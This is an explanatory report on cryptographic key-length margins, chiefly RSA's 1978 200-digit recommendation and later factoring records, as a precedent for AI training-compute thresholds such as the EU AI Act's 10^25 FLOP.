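# Key-length margins in cryptography as a precedent for AI compute thresholds

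## What are a key-length margin and a compute threshold?

A key-length margin is the extra length a cryptographer adds to an encryption key, beyond what the best current attack requires, to allow for faster machines and better methods of attack that nobody has found yet. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model, above which a law imposes a duty, a presumption or a prohibition. Cryptographers have set key-length margins since the 1970s, and governments have set compute thresholds since 2023. In both fields, someone has to choose a number and keep it for years while researchers improve the methods it was based on. Cryptography is worth examining as a precedent for AI because it has almost fifty years of records on how such choices turned out.

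### RSA and the length of a key

RSA is a widely used public-key cryptosystem, in which each user publishes one key for encrypting messages and keeps another private for decrypting them. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman's *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems* (1978) bases RSA on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. A computer can multiply two large primes almost instantly, but no one has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. The product, called the RSA modulus, is public.

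The paper's small example uses the primes 47 and 59. The recipient publishes their product, 2773, as the modulus, along with the number 17. To send the letters "IT", coded as 0920, the sender raises 920 to the 17th power, divides by 2773 and sends the remainder, 948. The recipient raises 948 to the power of the private key, 157, divides by 2773 and gets the remainder 920. The private key is derived from the primes. Subtracting one from each prime and multiplying the results gives 46 × 58 = 2668, and the recipient chooses the two exponents so that their product, 17 × 157 = 2669, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2668. An eavesdropper who factors 2773 into 47 and 59 can repeat this calculation to find 157 and read the messages.

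Anyone can factor 2773 by trying the primes in order (2, 3, 5 and so on), because the fifteenth prime, 47, divides it. For a 200-digit modulus that is the product of two 100-digit primes, the same method would have to try more than 10^96 primes first. But making such a modulus was easy even in the 1970s. Rivest and colleagues estimated that a user would test about 115 random odd numbers before finding a 100-digit prime, and that a fast computer of the time could find one in a minute or two.

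Attackers have much better methods than trying every prime, and those methods determine how hard factoring is. The fastest method known to Rivest and colleagues took about 1.4 × 10^10 operations to factor a 50-digit modulus and about 2.3 × 10^15 to factor a 100-digit one. Doubling the length therefore multiplied the attacker's work by roughly 160,000, but it multiplied the user's encryption time per block by at most eight, because that time grows no faster than the cube of the number of digits.

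Key length is the size of the modulus, in decimal digits or in bits (binary digits). Some of the RSA numbers, a set of moduli published as factoring challenges, are named for their length in digits and others for their length in bits, which causes some confusion. RSA-260 has 260 digits, or 862 bits, so it is larger than RSA-768, which has 768 bits. Cook pointed this out in *New RSA number factored* when Eric Lu factored RSA-260 in September 2026. Keys in everyday use are much longer than either. Scientific American put the practical minimum at about 2,000 bits.

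A key needs to be longer than the shortest one that nobody can break today, partly because the security of RSA has never rested on a proof. Rivest and colleagues conceded that no technique existed for proving an encryption scheme secure, and that the only available test was whether anyone could think of a way to break it. Choosing a key length therefore means guessing about attacks that have not been invented. The key also has to resist those attacks for as long as the secret matters, since an eavesdropper can store an encrypted message now and decrypt it once better methods exist.

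Outdated key lengths also persist in equipment. Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm*, mention a network switch with a $2,000 list price that they bought in 2018. It came with a default 768-bit RSA key, a length academic researchers had broken in 2009.

Estimates can change greatly even for machines that do not yet exist. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* reports a 20-fold fall, from a 2019 estimate of 20 million, in the number of physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) that an attacker would need to factor a 2048-bit modulus. The fall came entirely from theoretical improvements in algorithms and error correction, without any new machine coming into service. A key-length margin is the usual way to allow for such uncertainty, and RSA's designers included one when they recommended 200 digits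 in 1978.

### Training compute and FLOP

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a developer adjusts by running text through the model and correcting its predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares compute to the distance a car travels; FLOP per second would be the car's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.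 Training compute does not include inference compute, the computation that a finished model uses when people run it.

Developers do not need to watch the chips to get a figure. For many language models a short formula is good enough:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The six is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. As a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to correct the parameters, takes about twice as many, or four.

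In its guidelines for AI developers, the European Commission (2025) applies this formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The result is 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. At peak speed, 400 A100 chips would perform this much computation in a week. More realistically, it would take 800 chips running at half their peak speed. The count is rough, and the Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%.

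A compute threshold is a chosen point on this scale. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets one at 10^25 FLOP, about 130 times the total for the model above, and presumes that a general-purpose model beyond it poses "systemic risk". Regulators use training compute as a stand-in for risk, which is harder to measure. Heim and Koessler explain that more training compute tends to lower prediction error, which tends to increase capability, which in turn tends to increase risk. Each of these links is imprecise, and they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They still favour it as an initial filter, largely because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

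### Why the cost falls

Factoring a given modulus gets cheaper over time, and so does training a model to a given level of performance. Three things can cause this, and treating them as one creates a lot of confusion.

Hardware gets cheaper, so the same money buys more operations. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the operations available per dollar double every 2.1 years on the graphics chips used for machine learning. Software engineering gets better, so the same chips spend less time idle. Algorithms also get better, so the same job needs fewer operations, and *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* uses this reduction to distinguish algorithmic gains from hardware gains. In language models, algorithmic improvements might come from a new architecture (the way the model arranges its calculations), a new tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) or a new optimizer (the rule for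 adjusting parameters). *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists all three under the efficiency of the core learning algorithm.

A second formula in the European Commission's guidelines helps to keep these apart. It calculates training compute from the hardware side:

training compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation

If a developer trains the same model on the same data with chips that are twice as fast, the running time halves and the total number of operations stays the same. The same thing happens if engineers raise utilisation from 30% to 60%. Only a better algorithm lowers the total, by reaching the same result with fewer parameters, fewer tokens or less arithmetic on each token. The guidelines also let developers leave out operations that repeat earlier ones to save memory, so this technique does not change the count either.

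Researchers can therefore measure algorithmic progress in AI by holding the result fixed and counting operations. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports an earlier finding that, by 2019, developers could match the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, with 44 times fewer training FLOP. Because this figure counts operations, it excludes gains from cheaper chips.

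The causes of progress in factoring records are harder to separate, because people report the records in processor time, and processors change. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that the largest factored number had grown by about 5.5 digits a year over two decades. The computing power behind the records rose ten-thousand-fold over the same period, and Grace could not say how much of that increase came from better hardware.

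Boudot and colleagues found a cleaner test using the discrete logarithm, a problem related to factoring and attacked with the same family of methods. An earlier team had solved a 768-bit case, and the stage that needed the most computation had taken about 4,000 core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for a year). Boudot and colleagues were working on a 795-bit case, which should have been about 2.25 times harder overall by the standard formula. They ran their own program on processors identical to the earlier team's and found that the same stage of their case would need only about 3,100 core-years. Hardware cannot explain the difference, which they attributed to their choice of parameters, the many settings that control how the method runs.

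A better choice of settings is a little hard to classify as engineering or as a better algorithm, because the general method had not changed but achieved more with fewer resources. Hardware is clearly distinct from both, but the line between engineering and algorithms is blurry, at least when work is measured in processor time. Counting FLOP makes them easier to tell apart, because one can check whether the number of operations fell.

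Cheaper hardware does not change how much compute a given capability needs, so a threshold of 10^25 FLOP marks the same capability after chip prices fall as it did before. But lower prices let more developers reach the threshold. Heim and Koessler put the cost of the chips for a 10^25 FLOP training run at about $7 million in 2024. If prices keep halving every 2.1 years, the chips for the same run will cost about $3.5 million in 2026, and smaller companies will start to cross the threshold. The growing number of developers is a real problem for a regulator with limited staff.

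The AI Act is unclear on this point. It lists both "algorithmic improvements" and "increased hardware efficiency" as reasons for the Commission to amend the threshold, and Heim and Koessler suspect that the mention of hardware reflects a misunderstanding. They seem to be right if the phrase means cheaper chips. Raising the threshold because chips have become cheaper would spare small developers some paperwork but expose society to more risk.

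An attacker can break an RSA key once they can afford the whole computation, whether the savings come from cheaper processors, more efficient code or new mathematics. All three therefore reduce a key-length margin, whereas only better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given AI capability.

### The comparison

In the proposed parallel, a key length and a compute threshold are both fixed numbers that stand for a difficulty, and that difficulty shrinks as methods improve. A 2048-bit key stands for an amount of factoring work that no attacker can carry out. If someone finds a faster factoring method, the key becomes weaker even though its length stays the same. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP stands for the difficulty of building a model with a certain level of capability. If someone finds a better way to train, developers can reach that capability with, say, a fifth of the compute, and their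 models fall below the threshold. "Erosion" here means the gap between the fixed threshold and the compute that the capability now needs.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls erosion the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) goes further and argues that the amount of compute behind a model is an unreliable and changing indicator of how dangerous it is, and that thresholds in their current form will probably fail to reduce risk.

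The phrase "margin of safety" appears in writing on both key lengths and compute thresholds. Rivest and colleagues wrote that 200 digits gave "a margin of safety against future developments", and Heim and Koessler say that a threshold set below the most advanced current models creates a large "margin of safety". They also suggest a "safety buffer" of about a factor of ten, to allow for future improvements in what developers do to a model after its main training run. More caution means a longer key in cryptography but a lower compute threshold in AI regulation.

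Nobody seems to have drawn this comparison in print, though several authors have come close. Grace's report studies factoring and machine learning side by side, and AI Impacts' *Progress in general purpose factoring* later revised its factoring records. Grace wanted to know how fast software might improve once AI reached human level, not how long a legal threshold lasts.

*Sovereign by necessity* (2026) treats the failure of US export controls on encryption in the 1990s as a warning to governments that want to restrict access to AI models, because software and knowledge spread easily. Key length has also served as a legal threshold in export controls. According to *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019), governments amended the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, in 1998 to cover "strong" encryption as measured by key length. Longer keys were controlled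 and shorter ones were exempt. The rule used key length to identify encryption that governments wanted to restrict, not to provide a margin against future attacks.

This report therefore has to build the comparison between key-length margins and compute thresholds from cryptographers' work on factoring and key sizes and from policy work on training compute. The comparison also lacks the published objections that critics would have raised by now if it were more familiar.

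## What margin did RSA's designers recommend, and how long did it last?

In 1978 Rivest and colleagues recommended an RSA modulus of about 200 digits, though they thought 80 digits moderately secure at the time. The recommended length lasted until May 2005, when researchers published the factors of RSA-200. The designers wrote little about what they meant the extra digits to cover, so it is hard to say whether 27 years counts as a success.

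### The table behind the recommendation

RSA's designers supported their choice of 200 digits with a table and four sentences. The table gives the time an attacker would need using the fastest factoring method they knew, an unpublished one by Richard Schroeppel, on a computer performing one operation per microsecond.

| Digits in the modulus | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.4 × 10^10 | 3.9 hours |
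| 75 | 9.0 × 10^12 | 104 days |
| 100 | 2.3 × 10^15 | 74 years |
| 200 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 3.8 billion years |
| 300 | 1.5 × 10^29 | 4.9 × 10^15 years |
| 500 | 1.3 × 10^39 | 4.2 × 10^25 years |

The figures come from the formula for Schroeppel's method, which takes roughly exp(√(ln n × ln ln n)) steps to factor a modulus n, where ln is the natural logarithm. The work grows quickly with length, but each additional 100 digits multiplies it by less than the previous 100 did. Going from 100 digits to 200 multiplies the work by about 50 million, and going from 200 to 300 multiplies it by a little over a million.

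The designers added that users could choose more or fewer than 200 digits, depending on how they weighed speed against security. They wrote that an 80-digit modulus "provides moderate security against an attack using current technology", while 200 digits left a margin for "future developments". They presented this freedom to choose a length as an advantage over earlier encryption schemes.

An 80-digit modulus falls between the 75-digit and 100-digit rows, so "moderate security" meant between 104 days and 74 years of work for one computer. Breaking the recommended 200-digit modulus would take at least 50 million times as much work. The designers did not explain why they chose 200 digits rather than 150 or 300, and they set no date by which users should move to something longer.

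The table is also less exact than it looks. Atkins, Graff and colleagues point out in *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage* that the formula drops a correction term of unknown size, and they doubt that any of the table's digits are significant. The table also omits the last stage of the method, a large linear algebra calculation. With 1978 techniques, that stage would have added a great deal of work for longer numbers, so the designers probably understated how hard a 200-digit modulus was to factor at the time. Mathematicians later learned to exploit the fact that the matrices in this stage are mostly zeros, which brought the work back into line with the formula. Atkins and colleagues still consider the table a useful guide to how fast the work grows with length.

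### The 129-digit challenge

RSA's designers are better known for a 129-digit modulus than for the length they recommended. In August 1977, six months before the journal article appeared, Gardner's *A new kind of cipher that would take millions of years to break* introduced RSA to the readers of Scientific American. The column included a message that the designers had encrypted with the 129-digit modulus, and they offered $100 to the first person to decode it. That modulus was 71 digits shorter than the length they later recommended, so how long it lasted does not show how well the recommendation held up.

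The column also included Rivest's estimate that factoring the product of two 63-digit primes would take about 40 quadrillion years. People often attach this figure to the challenge number, as MIT News does in *Rivest unlocks cryptography's past, looks toward future*, but the estimate was for a smaller number, with 125 or 126 digits. Cook (2025), in *Looking back at Martin Gardner's RSA article*, distinguishes the two numbers.

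The estimate of 40 quadrillion years is inconsistent with the designers' own table, whether the modulus has 126 or 129 digits. The table implies that factoring a modulus of either length would take between 74 years and 3.8 billion years. The estimate is ten million times the upper figure, and a modulus would need more than 300 digits to reach it.

The speed of the assumed computer cannot explain the gap either. Atkins and colleagues traced the estimate to a letter from Rivest to Gardner, which assumed a machine that could multiply two 125-digit numbers and reduce the result in one nanosecond. Such a machine would carry out 1.3 × 10^33 multiplications in 40 quadrillion years. Atkins and colleagues thought it was still hard to imagine in 1994, though Gardner's readers learned only that the estimate assumed "the fastest of today's computers".

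Rivest could not remember where the figure came from, so Atkins and colleagues tried to reconstruct it. The best published method in 1977 was probably Pollard's rho, whose running time depends on the size of the smaller prime. For a 63-digit prime, it needs at most 1.3 × 10^32 multiplications, exactly a tenth of the number implied by the letter. Atkins and colleagues suspect that Rivest used this method and miscounted the zeros, in which case he should have written 4 quadrillion years.

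If they are right, most of the gap between the column and the table comes from the choice of algorithm. The same people published both estimates within six months of each other, and the second was at least millions of times lower, even though it assumed a slower machine. Anyone who had chosen a key length based on the first estimate would have had to reconsider it even if computers had not become faster.

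Gardner mentioned that someone might find a fast factoring algorithm, a possibility the designers thought "extremely remote". Atkins and colleagues quote Shamir recalling a belief that the message would never be recovered. The message stayed secret until April 1994, when their team factored the modulus with the quadratic sieve, a method that did not exist in 1977. Rivest's letter had set an expiry date of April 1, 1982 for the prize, but Gardner had not printed it and everyone involved had forgotten it, so the team got its $100. Rivest calls the 40-quadrillion-year estimate "infamous" in *The Early Days of RSA*, the slides for his Turing Award lecture.

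### How the 200-digit margin ended

The recommended length of 200 digits lasted eleven years longer than the challenge. *Integer Factoring Records* credits Bahr, Boehm, Franke and Kleinjung with factoring RSA-200 on May 9, 2005. A week earlier, another team had set the previous record for a general number, 176 digits.

The computation was large but not extraordinary. Most of the work in modern factoring is sieving, a search for numerical relations that many computers can share. MathWorld (2005) reported that researchers did the sieving on machines at scientific institutes in Bonn, Essen and Amsterdam. According to the Wikinews article *Two hundred digit number factored*, it took the equivalent of 55 years on a single 2.2 GHz processor, while the estimate in the 1978 table was 3.8 billion years.

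Better methods account for more of that difference than faster machines do. Going from 3.8 billion years to 55 is a reduction by a factor of about 70 million. The designers had assumed a million operations per second, and the processor ran at 2.2 billion cycles per second. If one cycle counts as one operation, hardware accounts for a factor of about 2,200, which leaves a factor of roughly 30,000 for better methods. This estimate is crude because the 55 years cover only the sieving, a clock cycle is not the same as an operation, and the table was never precise. With Schroeppel's method and the hardware of 2005, the table's figure would have fallen only to about 1.7 million processor-years.

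The comparison is cleaner for the 100-digit row. RSA Laboratories (1999) lists the factoring of RSA-100, in April 1991, at 7 MIPS-years. A MIPS-year is the work a computer does in one year at a million instructions per second, which is close to the speed the designers had assumed. They had estimated 74 years for 100 digits, so better methods had cut the work about tenfold at roughly the same computing speed.

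The reduction in work was tenfold at 100 digits but a factor of tens of thousands at 200 digits because the record-setters used different algorithms. They factored RSA-100 with the quadratic sieve and RSA-200 with the newer number field sieve, for which the work grows more slowly as the modulus gets longer. Later mathematics therefore reduced the work of breaking the longest keys the most, and each digit the designers added for safety increased that work by less than their table implied.

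A team at Sandia National Laboratories factored a 71-digit number in 1984, and the 100-digit RSA-100 was factored in 1991, so 80-digit moduli came within reach sometime between those dates. A user who followed the recommendation in 1978 instead of settling for 80 digits gained at least 14 more years of security. By the designers' cube rule for encryption time, each block took this user at most about 16 times as long to encrypt.

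But a 200-digit key lasted 27 years only if it was made in 1978. One generated in 1995, following the paper, lasted ten. The public record also gives only the latest date at which such keys became breakable, since an organisation that could assemble 55 processor-years of computing before 2005 could have broken one without announcing it.

### Forecasts made along the way

Experts tried several times to predict how long various keys would last. Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* lists low, average and high figures from Rivest, labeled "optimistic" recommendations, for every fifth year from 1990 to 2020. Here they are in decimal digits, next to the largest general number that anyone had publicly factored by the end of each year.

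| Year | Low | Average | High | Actual record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 122 | 163 | 421 | 129 (RSA-129) |
| 2005 | 132 | 181 | 490 | 200 (RSA-200) |
| 2015 | 142 | 199 | 567 | 232 (RSA-768) |
| 2020 | 147 | 204 | 607 | 250 (RSA-250) |

The record stayed inside Rivest's range throughout, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the range was so wide: 147 to 607 digits for 2020. His average forecast is the more useful test. It was 34 digits too high in 1995, 19 too low in 2005 and 46 too low in 2020. Over those 25 years, the average forecast rose by 41 digits, while the record rose by 121.

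On the average figures, a 200-digit key made in 1990 would have lasted 25 years, until about 2015. RSA-200, a number of that length, was factored in 2005. Rivest's 1977 estimate had already failed, or was about to, when he made this forecast, yet he still expected factoring to advance at only about a third of the pace it did.

Paul Leyland, later a member of the RSA-129 team, made a rather better forecast with less effort. In February 1993, a newsgroup reader asked about key lengths in the encryption program PGP and whether the advice to use 200 digits still made sense. Thornburg (2010) reposted Leyland's reply to a cryptography mailing list in *1280-Bit RSA*. Leyland thought 200 digits, or about 664 bits, was still suitable for routine use. He wrote that a determined attacker could already break 384 bits, that 512 bits might be within reach in a few years, and that 1024 bits "should be ok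 for a few decades".

These forecasts all held up. A group broke a 384-bit PGP key in 1995, and researchers factored a 512-bit modulus in August 1999. In February 2020, 27 years after the post, the factoring record was about 830 bits. However, "a few decades" is a loose forecast that is easy to meet, and Leyland admitted to "handwaving furiously". Thornburg concluded that a safety margin is worth having because progress in factoring is hard to predict.

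Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T Bell Laboratories, published the most careful forecast in RSA Laboratories' *CryptoBytes* in 1995. He began with a history of failed predictions. The economist W. Stanley Jevons conjectured in 1874 that nobody but himself would ever know the factors of the ten-digit number 8,616,460,799, but Bancroft Brown found them around 1925. John Brillhart and John Selfridge wrote in 1967 that trying to factor a number of 25 or more digits would generally bring only frustration. Three years later, Brillhart and Mike Morrison factored a 39-digit number. In 1976 Richard Guy said he would be surprised if anyone regularly factored 80-digit numbers before the end of the century. Odlyzko concluded that every estimate had been too low, mainly because nobody had foreseen better algorithms.

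He therefore allowed for progress in algorithms and hardware separately. For hardware, he assumed that processors would keep doubling in speed every 18 months and that a handful of insiders at a company or university might secretly use 100,000 computers in 2004. This would give them about 10^8 MIPS-years, enough to factor a modulus of about 768 bits with the number field sieve as it then stood.

Odlyzko estimated future progress in algorithms from the previous twenty years. With the favoured method of the 1970s, factoring a 129-digit number should have needed 6 × 10^11 times as much computing as factoring a 45-digit one. It had needed only about 5 × 10^6 times as much. Better methods had saved a factor of about 100,000, which he judged comparable, on a logarithmic scale, to the growth in computing power. He assumed the same would happen again, so he raised his forecast for 2004 from 768 bits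 to 1024. He expected 1500 bits or more for 2014.

This time the projection overestimated progress in factoring. Kleinjung and colleagues did not factor RSA-768 until December 2009, and it was still the record in 2014, at about half the length Odlyzko had projected. The number field sieve remained the record-setting method, and nobody published the major new algorithm he had allowed for. His figures concerned covert attacks, which would not appear in a list of records, but he expected open projects to have about twenty times as much computing power as covert ones in 2004, and no open project came close to 1024 bits. Odlyzko had asked readers not to treat his projections as firm forecasts.

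### Did the designers allow for algorithms, hardware or both?

Odlyzko made separate allowances for faster computers and better mathematics, so we can see which one was wrong. The 1978 paper does not separate them. Its phrase "future developments" could mean either or both, and the contrast with "current technology" suggests, if anything, that RSA's designers thought first of computers.

The rest of the paper shows that Rivest and colleagues were also thinking about algorithms. They advised users to choose primes with certain properties, to gain "additional protection against sophisticated factoring algorithms". They wanted other researchers to examine very closely how difficult factoring is, and thought it desirable to find alternative functions in case RSA someday proved inadequate. So they probably meant the margin to cover both, without estimating how much either would need.

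They may also have had too much faith in the history of the problem. They argued that famous mathematicians had worked on factoring for three hundred years without finding a fast method, so their system was already "partially certified". But Rivest later wrote in his lecture slides that the difficulty of factoring was "not well studied then", and he told MIT News that there had been little active research on it when the three men devised RSA. RSA gave people a strong practical reason to work on factoring, and the quadratic sieve and the number field sieve both came afterwards.

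## Why did factoring RSA-129 become so cheap?

In 1994, factoring RSA-129 took about 600 volunteers, more than 1,600 machines and seven months. In 2015, a hobbyist did it in little more than a day on rented computers for about $30. Switching to a newer algorithm, the number field sieve, reduced the work only about sevenfold. Faster processors and better software account for the remaining factor of roughly 800. The choice of algorithm matters much more for longer numbers.

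### The volunteers and the hobbyist

The 1994 team chose the quadratic sieve, already an old method, because it was reliable and well understood. Volunteers on the Internet ran the sieving program on idle workstations. According to Atkins and colleagues, these machines found about 80% of the 8.4 million relations the team collected, and a few massively parallel computers found the rest. The sieving took just under 220 days. One of the parallel computers then did the linear algebra in 45 hours, and the team had the factors on April 2, 1994.

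The team put the total at 4,000 to 6,000 MIPS-years and warned that the figure was very approximate. A MIPS-year is a fair unit only if a processor with twice the rating finishes in half the time. Sieving programs spend most of their time fetching data from scattered places in memory, so the processor's rating is a poor guide to their speed, and years on a named machine are a safer basis for comparison. The same job would have taken 120 years on a Sparc 10 workstation, or about 4,000 MIPS-years, and 1,100 years on a much slower Sun 3/50, or only 1,700 MIPS-years.

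Nat McHugh factored RSA-129 again in 2015, using about $30 of the $300 free credit that Google offered new users of its cloud. He ran CADO-NFS, a free program for the number field sieve, on four virtual machines with eight processors in total. When he checked after 22 hours, the sieving had finished but the next stage had crashed, apparently because the machine had only 1.8 GB of memory. He moved the job to a machine with 13 GB and had the answer a few hours later.

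The source for this result is a blog post by one hobbyist, McHugh. Anyone can check the factors by multiplying them, but only McHugh's account supports the times and the price. They are believable, because a more impressive result appeared in a peer-reviewed paper the same year. *Factoring as a Service*, by Valenta, Cohney and colleagues, reports factoring 512-bit moduli, which have 155 digits, in under four hours for $75 on Amazon's cloud. A 512-bit modulus takes dozens of times as much work as RSA-129, so $30 for RSA-129 looks rather high by comparison.

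The price of the 512-bit result can also be compared with an estimate from 1994. Volunteers donated the computing time for RSA-129, but Atkins and colleagues concluded that 512-bit keys were vulnerable to any organisation willing to spend a few million dollars and wait a few months. By 2015 the price of factoring a 512-bit key had fallen by a factor of tens of thousands.

Valenta and colleagues list the steps in between. A large academic team needed seven months to factor a 512-bit modulus in 1999. In 2009 someone did it on a single machine in two and a half months, and in 2012 someone else did it in 72 hours on one rented Amazon machine. All of these efforts used the number field sieve, so the improvement didn't come from a new algorithm. These are elapsed times, though, and much of the last drop, from 72 hours to four, came from renting many machines at once. The computation still took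 about 3,200 processor-hours. The team's difficulties were mostly practical, such as dividing work among machines, slow connections between them, and sudden rises in Amazon's prices.

Many servers still accepted 512-bit keys when breaking one became this cheap. In March 2015, 8.9 million secure web servers, or 26% of those surveyed, supported the short RSA keys that old US export rules had required. By September the share had dropped to about 8%.

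### What the newer algorithm saved

The best evidence on the algorithm's contribution dates from 1996. *A World Wide Number Field Sieve Factoring Record*, by Cowie, Dodson and colleagues, reports the factoring of RSA-130, which is one digit longer than RSA-129. Sieving for RSA-130 with the number field sieve would have taken 16.5 years on a Sparc 10 workstation with 24 MB of memory free for the job, compared with about 120 years for RSA-129 with the quadratic sieve. Both estimates are for the same workstation, so faster hardware cannot explain why the newer method did a slightly harder job in less than 15% of the time.

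The number field sieve reduces only the sieving work. The linear algebra that follows is harder, and the matrix for RSA-130 had about seven times as many rows and columns as the one for RSA-129. Cowie and colleagues acknowledged that their method had not yet overtaken the older one in this step. McHugh's memory failure also came after the sieving, when the computation moves from many machines to one.

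The Sparc figures allow a rough split of the fall between 1994 and 2015. McHugh's eight processors sieved for at most 22 hours, or 176 processor-hours, which is about 6,000 times less than 120 years. The change of algorithm accounts for a factor of about seven. The remaining factor of about 800 is the difference between running the number field sieve on a workstation of the early 1990s and on a cloud processor in 2015. Hardware accounts for only part of that factor, because programmers also improved the number field sieve software over those two decades. The blog post does not contain enough information to divide it further.

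Factoring with the quadratic sieve would have become cheap as well. Atkins and colleagues suspected that RSA-129 was the last big number anyone would factor with it, and they thought a 512-bit modulus would need at least 500,000 MIPS-years. In *cuda-mpqs* (July 2026), Heinrichs and Januszewski reported factoring a 512-bit modulus with the quadratic sieve on graphics processing units (GPUs), which developers also use to train AI models. It took about 700 GPU-hours, or about a month on one GPU.

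McHugh factored RSA-100 in two and a half hours on one cloud machine in 2015, using the newer algorithm. Heinrichs and Januszewski took 51 seconds on one data-centre GPU, using the older one. A 25-watt circuit board took 40 minutes.

Algorithms can look far more important if the comparison starts in 1977. Rivest's estimate of 40 quadrillion years assumed an imaginary, extremely fast machine. Atkins and colleagues calculated that the same machine would have a fair chance of factoring RSA-129 in two months with the elliptic curve method, which mathematicians invented later. This 240-quadrillion-fold speedup comes entirely from better methods.

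But the factor of 240 quadrillion mostly reflects how poor a method the 1977 estimate assumed. The formula that RSA's designers published only six months later gives about 19,000 years for a 129-digit modulus on a computer performing a million operations per second. The volunteers used 4,000 to 6,000 MIPS-years. By this comparison, sixteen years of better methods reduced the computation by a factor of about four. The formula is too rough to make that figure reliable, but the reduction is clearly far smaller than 240 quadrillion. Measuring algorithmic progress requires choosing an old method as the baseline, and here the result depends almost entirely on that choice.

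### Why the saving grows with the length of the number

Mathematicians have published formulas for how the running time of each sieve grows with the modulus n. Leaving out a correction term in each, they are:

quadratic sieve: exp( (ln n)^(1/2) × (ln ln n)^(1/2) )

number field sieve: exp( 1.923 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3) )

Here exp(x) means e raised to the power x, and 1.923 is the cube root of 64/9. Because ln n is proportional to the number of digits in n, and ln ln n hardly changes as n gets longer, the exponent for the quadratic sieve grows a little faster than the square root of the number of digits, and the exponent for the number field sieve a little faster than the cube root.

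Small differences in the exponent matter because it is the power to which e is raised. Going from 100 digits to 200 raises the quadratic sieve's exponent from 35.4 to 53.1, which multiplies the work by 50 million, the same increase as in the 1978 table. The number field sieve's exponent rises from 36.5 to 49.8, which multiplies the work by about 600,000. Doubling the length in this range therefore improves the number field sieve's speed relative to the quadratic sieve by a factor of about 85.

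The factor of 1.923 puts the number field sieve at a disadvantage on short numbers. Taken literally, the formulas give the two methods equal running times somewhere between 120 and 125 digits. RSA-129 is just beyond that point, which helps to explain why the newer algorithm saved so little computation on it. In practice the number field sieve overtook the older method at a smaller size, and experiments before 1994 already suggested that this happened well below 116 digits.

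Cowie and colleagues used the formulas to estimate the effort needed to factor a 512-bit number. The quadratic sieve would need about 100 times the sieving it had needed for RSA-129. The number field sieve would need about 30 times what it had needed for RSA-130, which is less than five times the effort spent on RSA-129. The number field sieve's advantage would grow from sevenfold at 130 digits to more than twentyfold at 155 digits, the length of a 512-bit number. They wrote that 512-bit keys had "a disturbingly small security margin". Researchers factored a 512-bit key three years later.

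The formulas are better at comparing the computation needed for two sizes of number than at predicting the computation needed for either. Heinrichs and Januszewski needed about 49,000 times as much GPU time for their 512-bit number as for RSA-100, and the quadratic sieve formula comes within 50% of that ratio. But the formulas omit correction terms, which can hide large improvements. The quadratic sieve formula is the same one that RSA's designers used in 1978 for Schroeppel's method, so it doesn't reflect whatever computation the quadratic sieve saved on RSA-129. Boudot and colleagues warn that the correction term in the number field sieve's formula is just as troublesome and "easily swallows" many real gains in speed.

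### Progress within one algorithm

Every factoring record for general numbers since 1996 has used the number field sieve, but the method has improved over that time. The best measurement of this comes from Boudot and colleagues, who compared their 795-bit discrete logarithm computation with a 768-bit record from about three years earlier, using identical processors. After adjusting for the harder problem, they found that the main stage of their computation was nearly three times as efficient.

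This measurement is of discrete logarithms, not factoring. In 2019 the same team used the same software to factor RSA-240, which is also 795 bits long, in 953 core-years. But the previous factoring record, RSA-768, was ten years old by then, and the team thought a comparison with it "would have very limited meaning". Factoring probably improved too, since the two problems share most of their methods.

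The team had built a testing framework to predict how the sieve's many settings would interact. They also used techniques that specialists had known for some time, including one that had never been used in a record factorization of a general number. Although this careful tuning and these neglected techniques weren't a new algorithm, their combined gain on a logarithmic scale was a little more than half the gain from switching from the quadratic sieve to the number field sieve at 130 digits.

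An overall split between hardware and algorithms would be more useful than these isolated comparisons, but Grace's 2013 report does not give one for factoring. Its range for gains from algorithms, roughly 50 to 100% of the gains from hardware, summarises several fields, including chess programs and physics simulations.

The figure of 50 to 100% does not show how much of the fall in the cost of factoring RSA-129 came from algorithms, because the factoring records are hard to compare. Teams had no time limit and spent far more computing on later numbers than on earlier ones. The unit of computing also changes in 2000, from MIPS-years to years on a 1 GHz processor, and Grace had to convert between them at a rough rate of 1,000 to one. She would have preferred to know how many digits a team could factor in a fixed time, which would at least have removed the effect of growing effort. The Sparc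 comparison is much narrower, but it does concern factoring.

### The records of 2020 and 2026

The largest factored number has grown from 795 to 896 bits since 2019.

| Number | Digits | Bits | Factored | Published work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-240 | 240 | 795 | November 2019 | 953 core-years |
| RSA-250 | 250 | 829 | February 2020 | about 2,700 core-years |
| RSA-260 | 260 | 862 | September 2026 | about 13 GPU-years |
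| RSA-896 | 270 | 896 | September 2026 | about 30 GPU-years |

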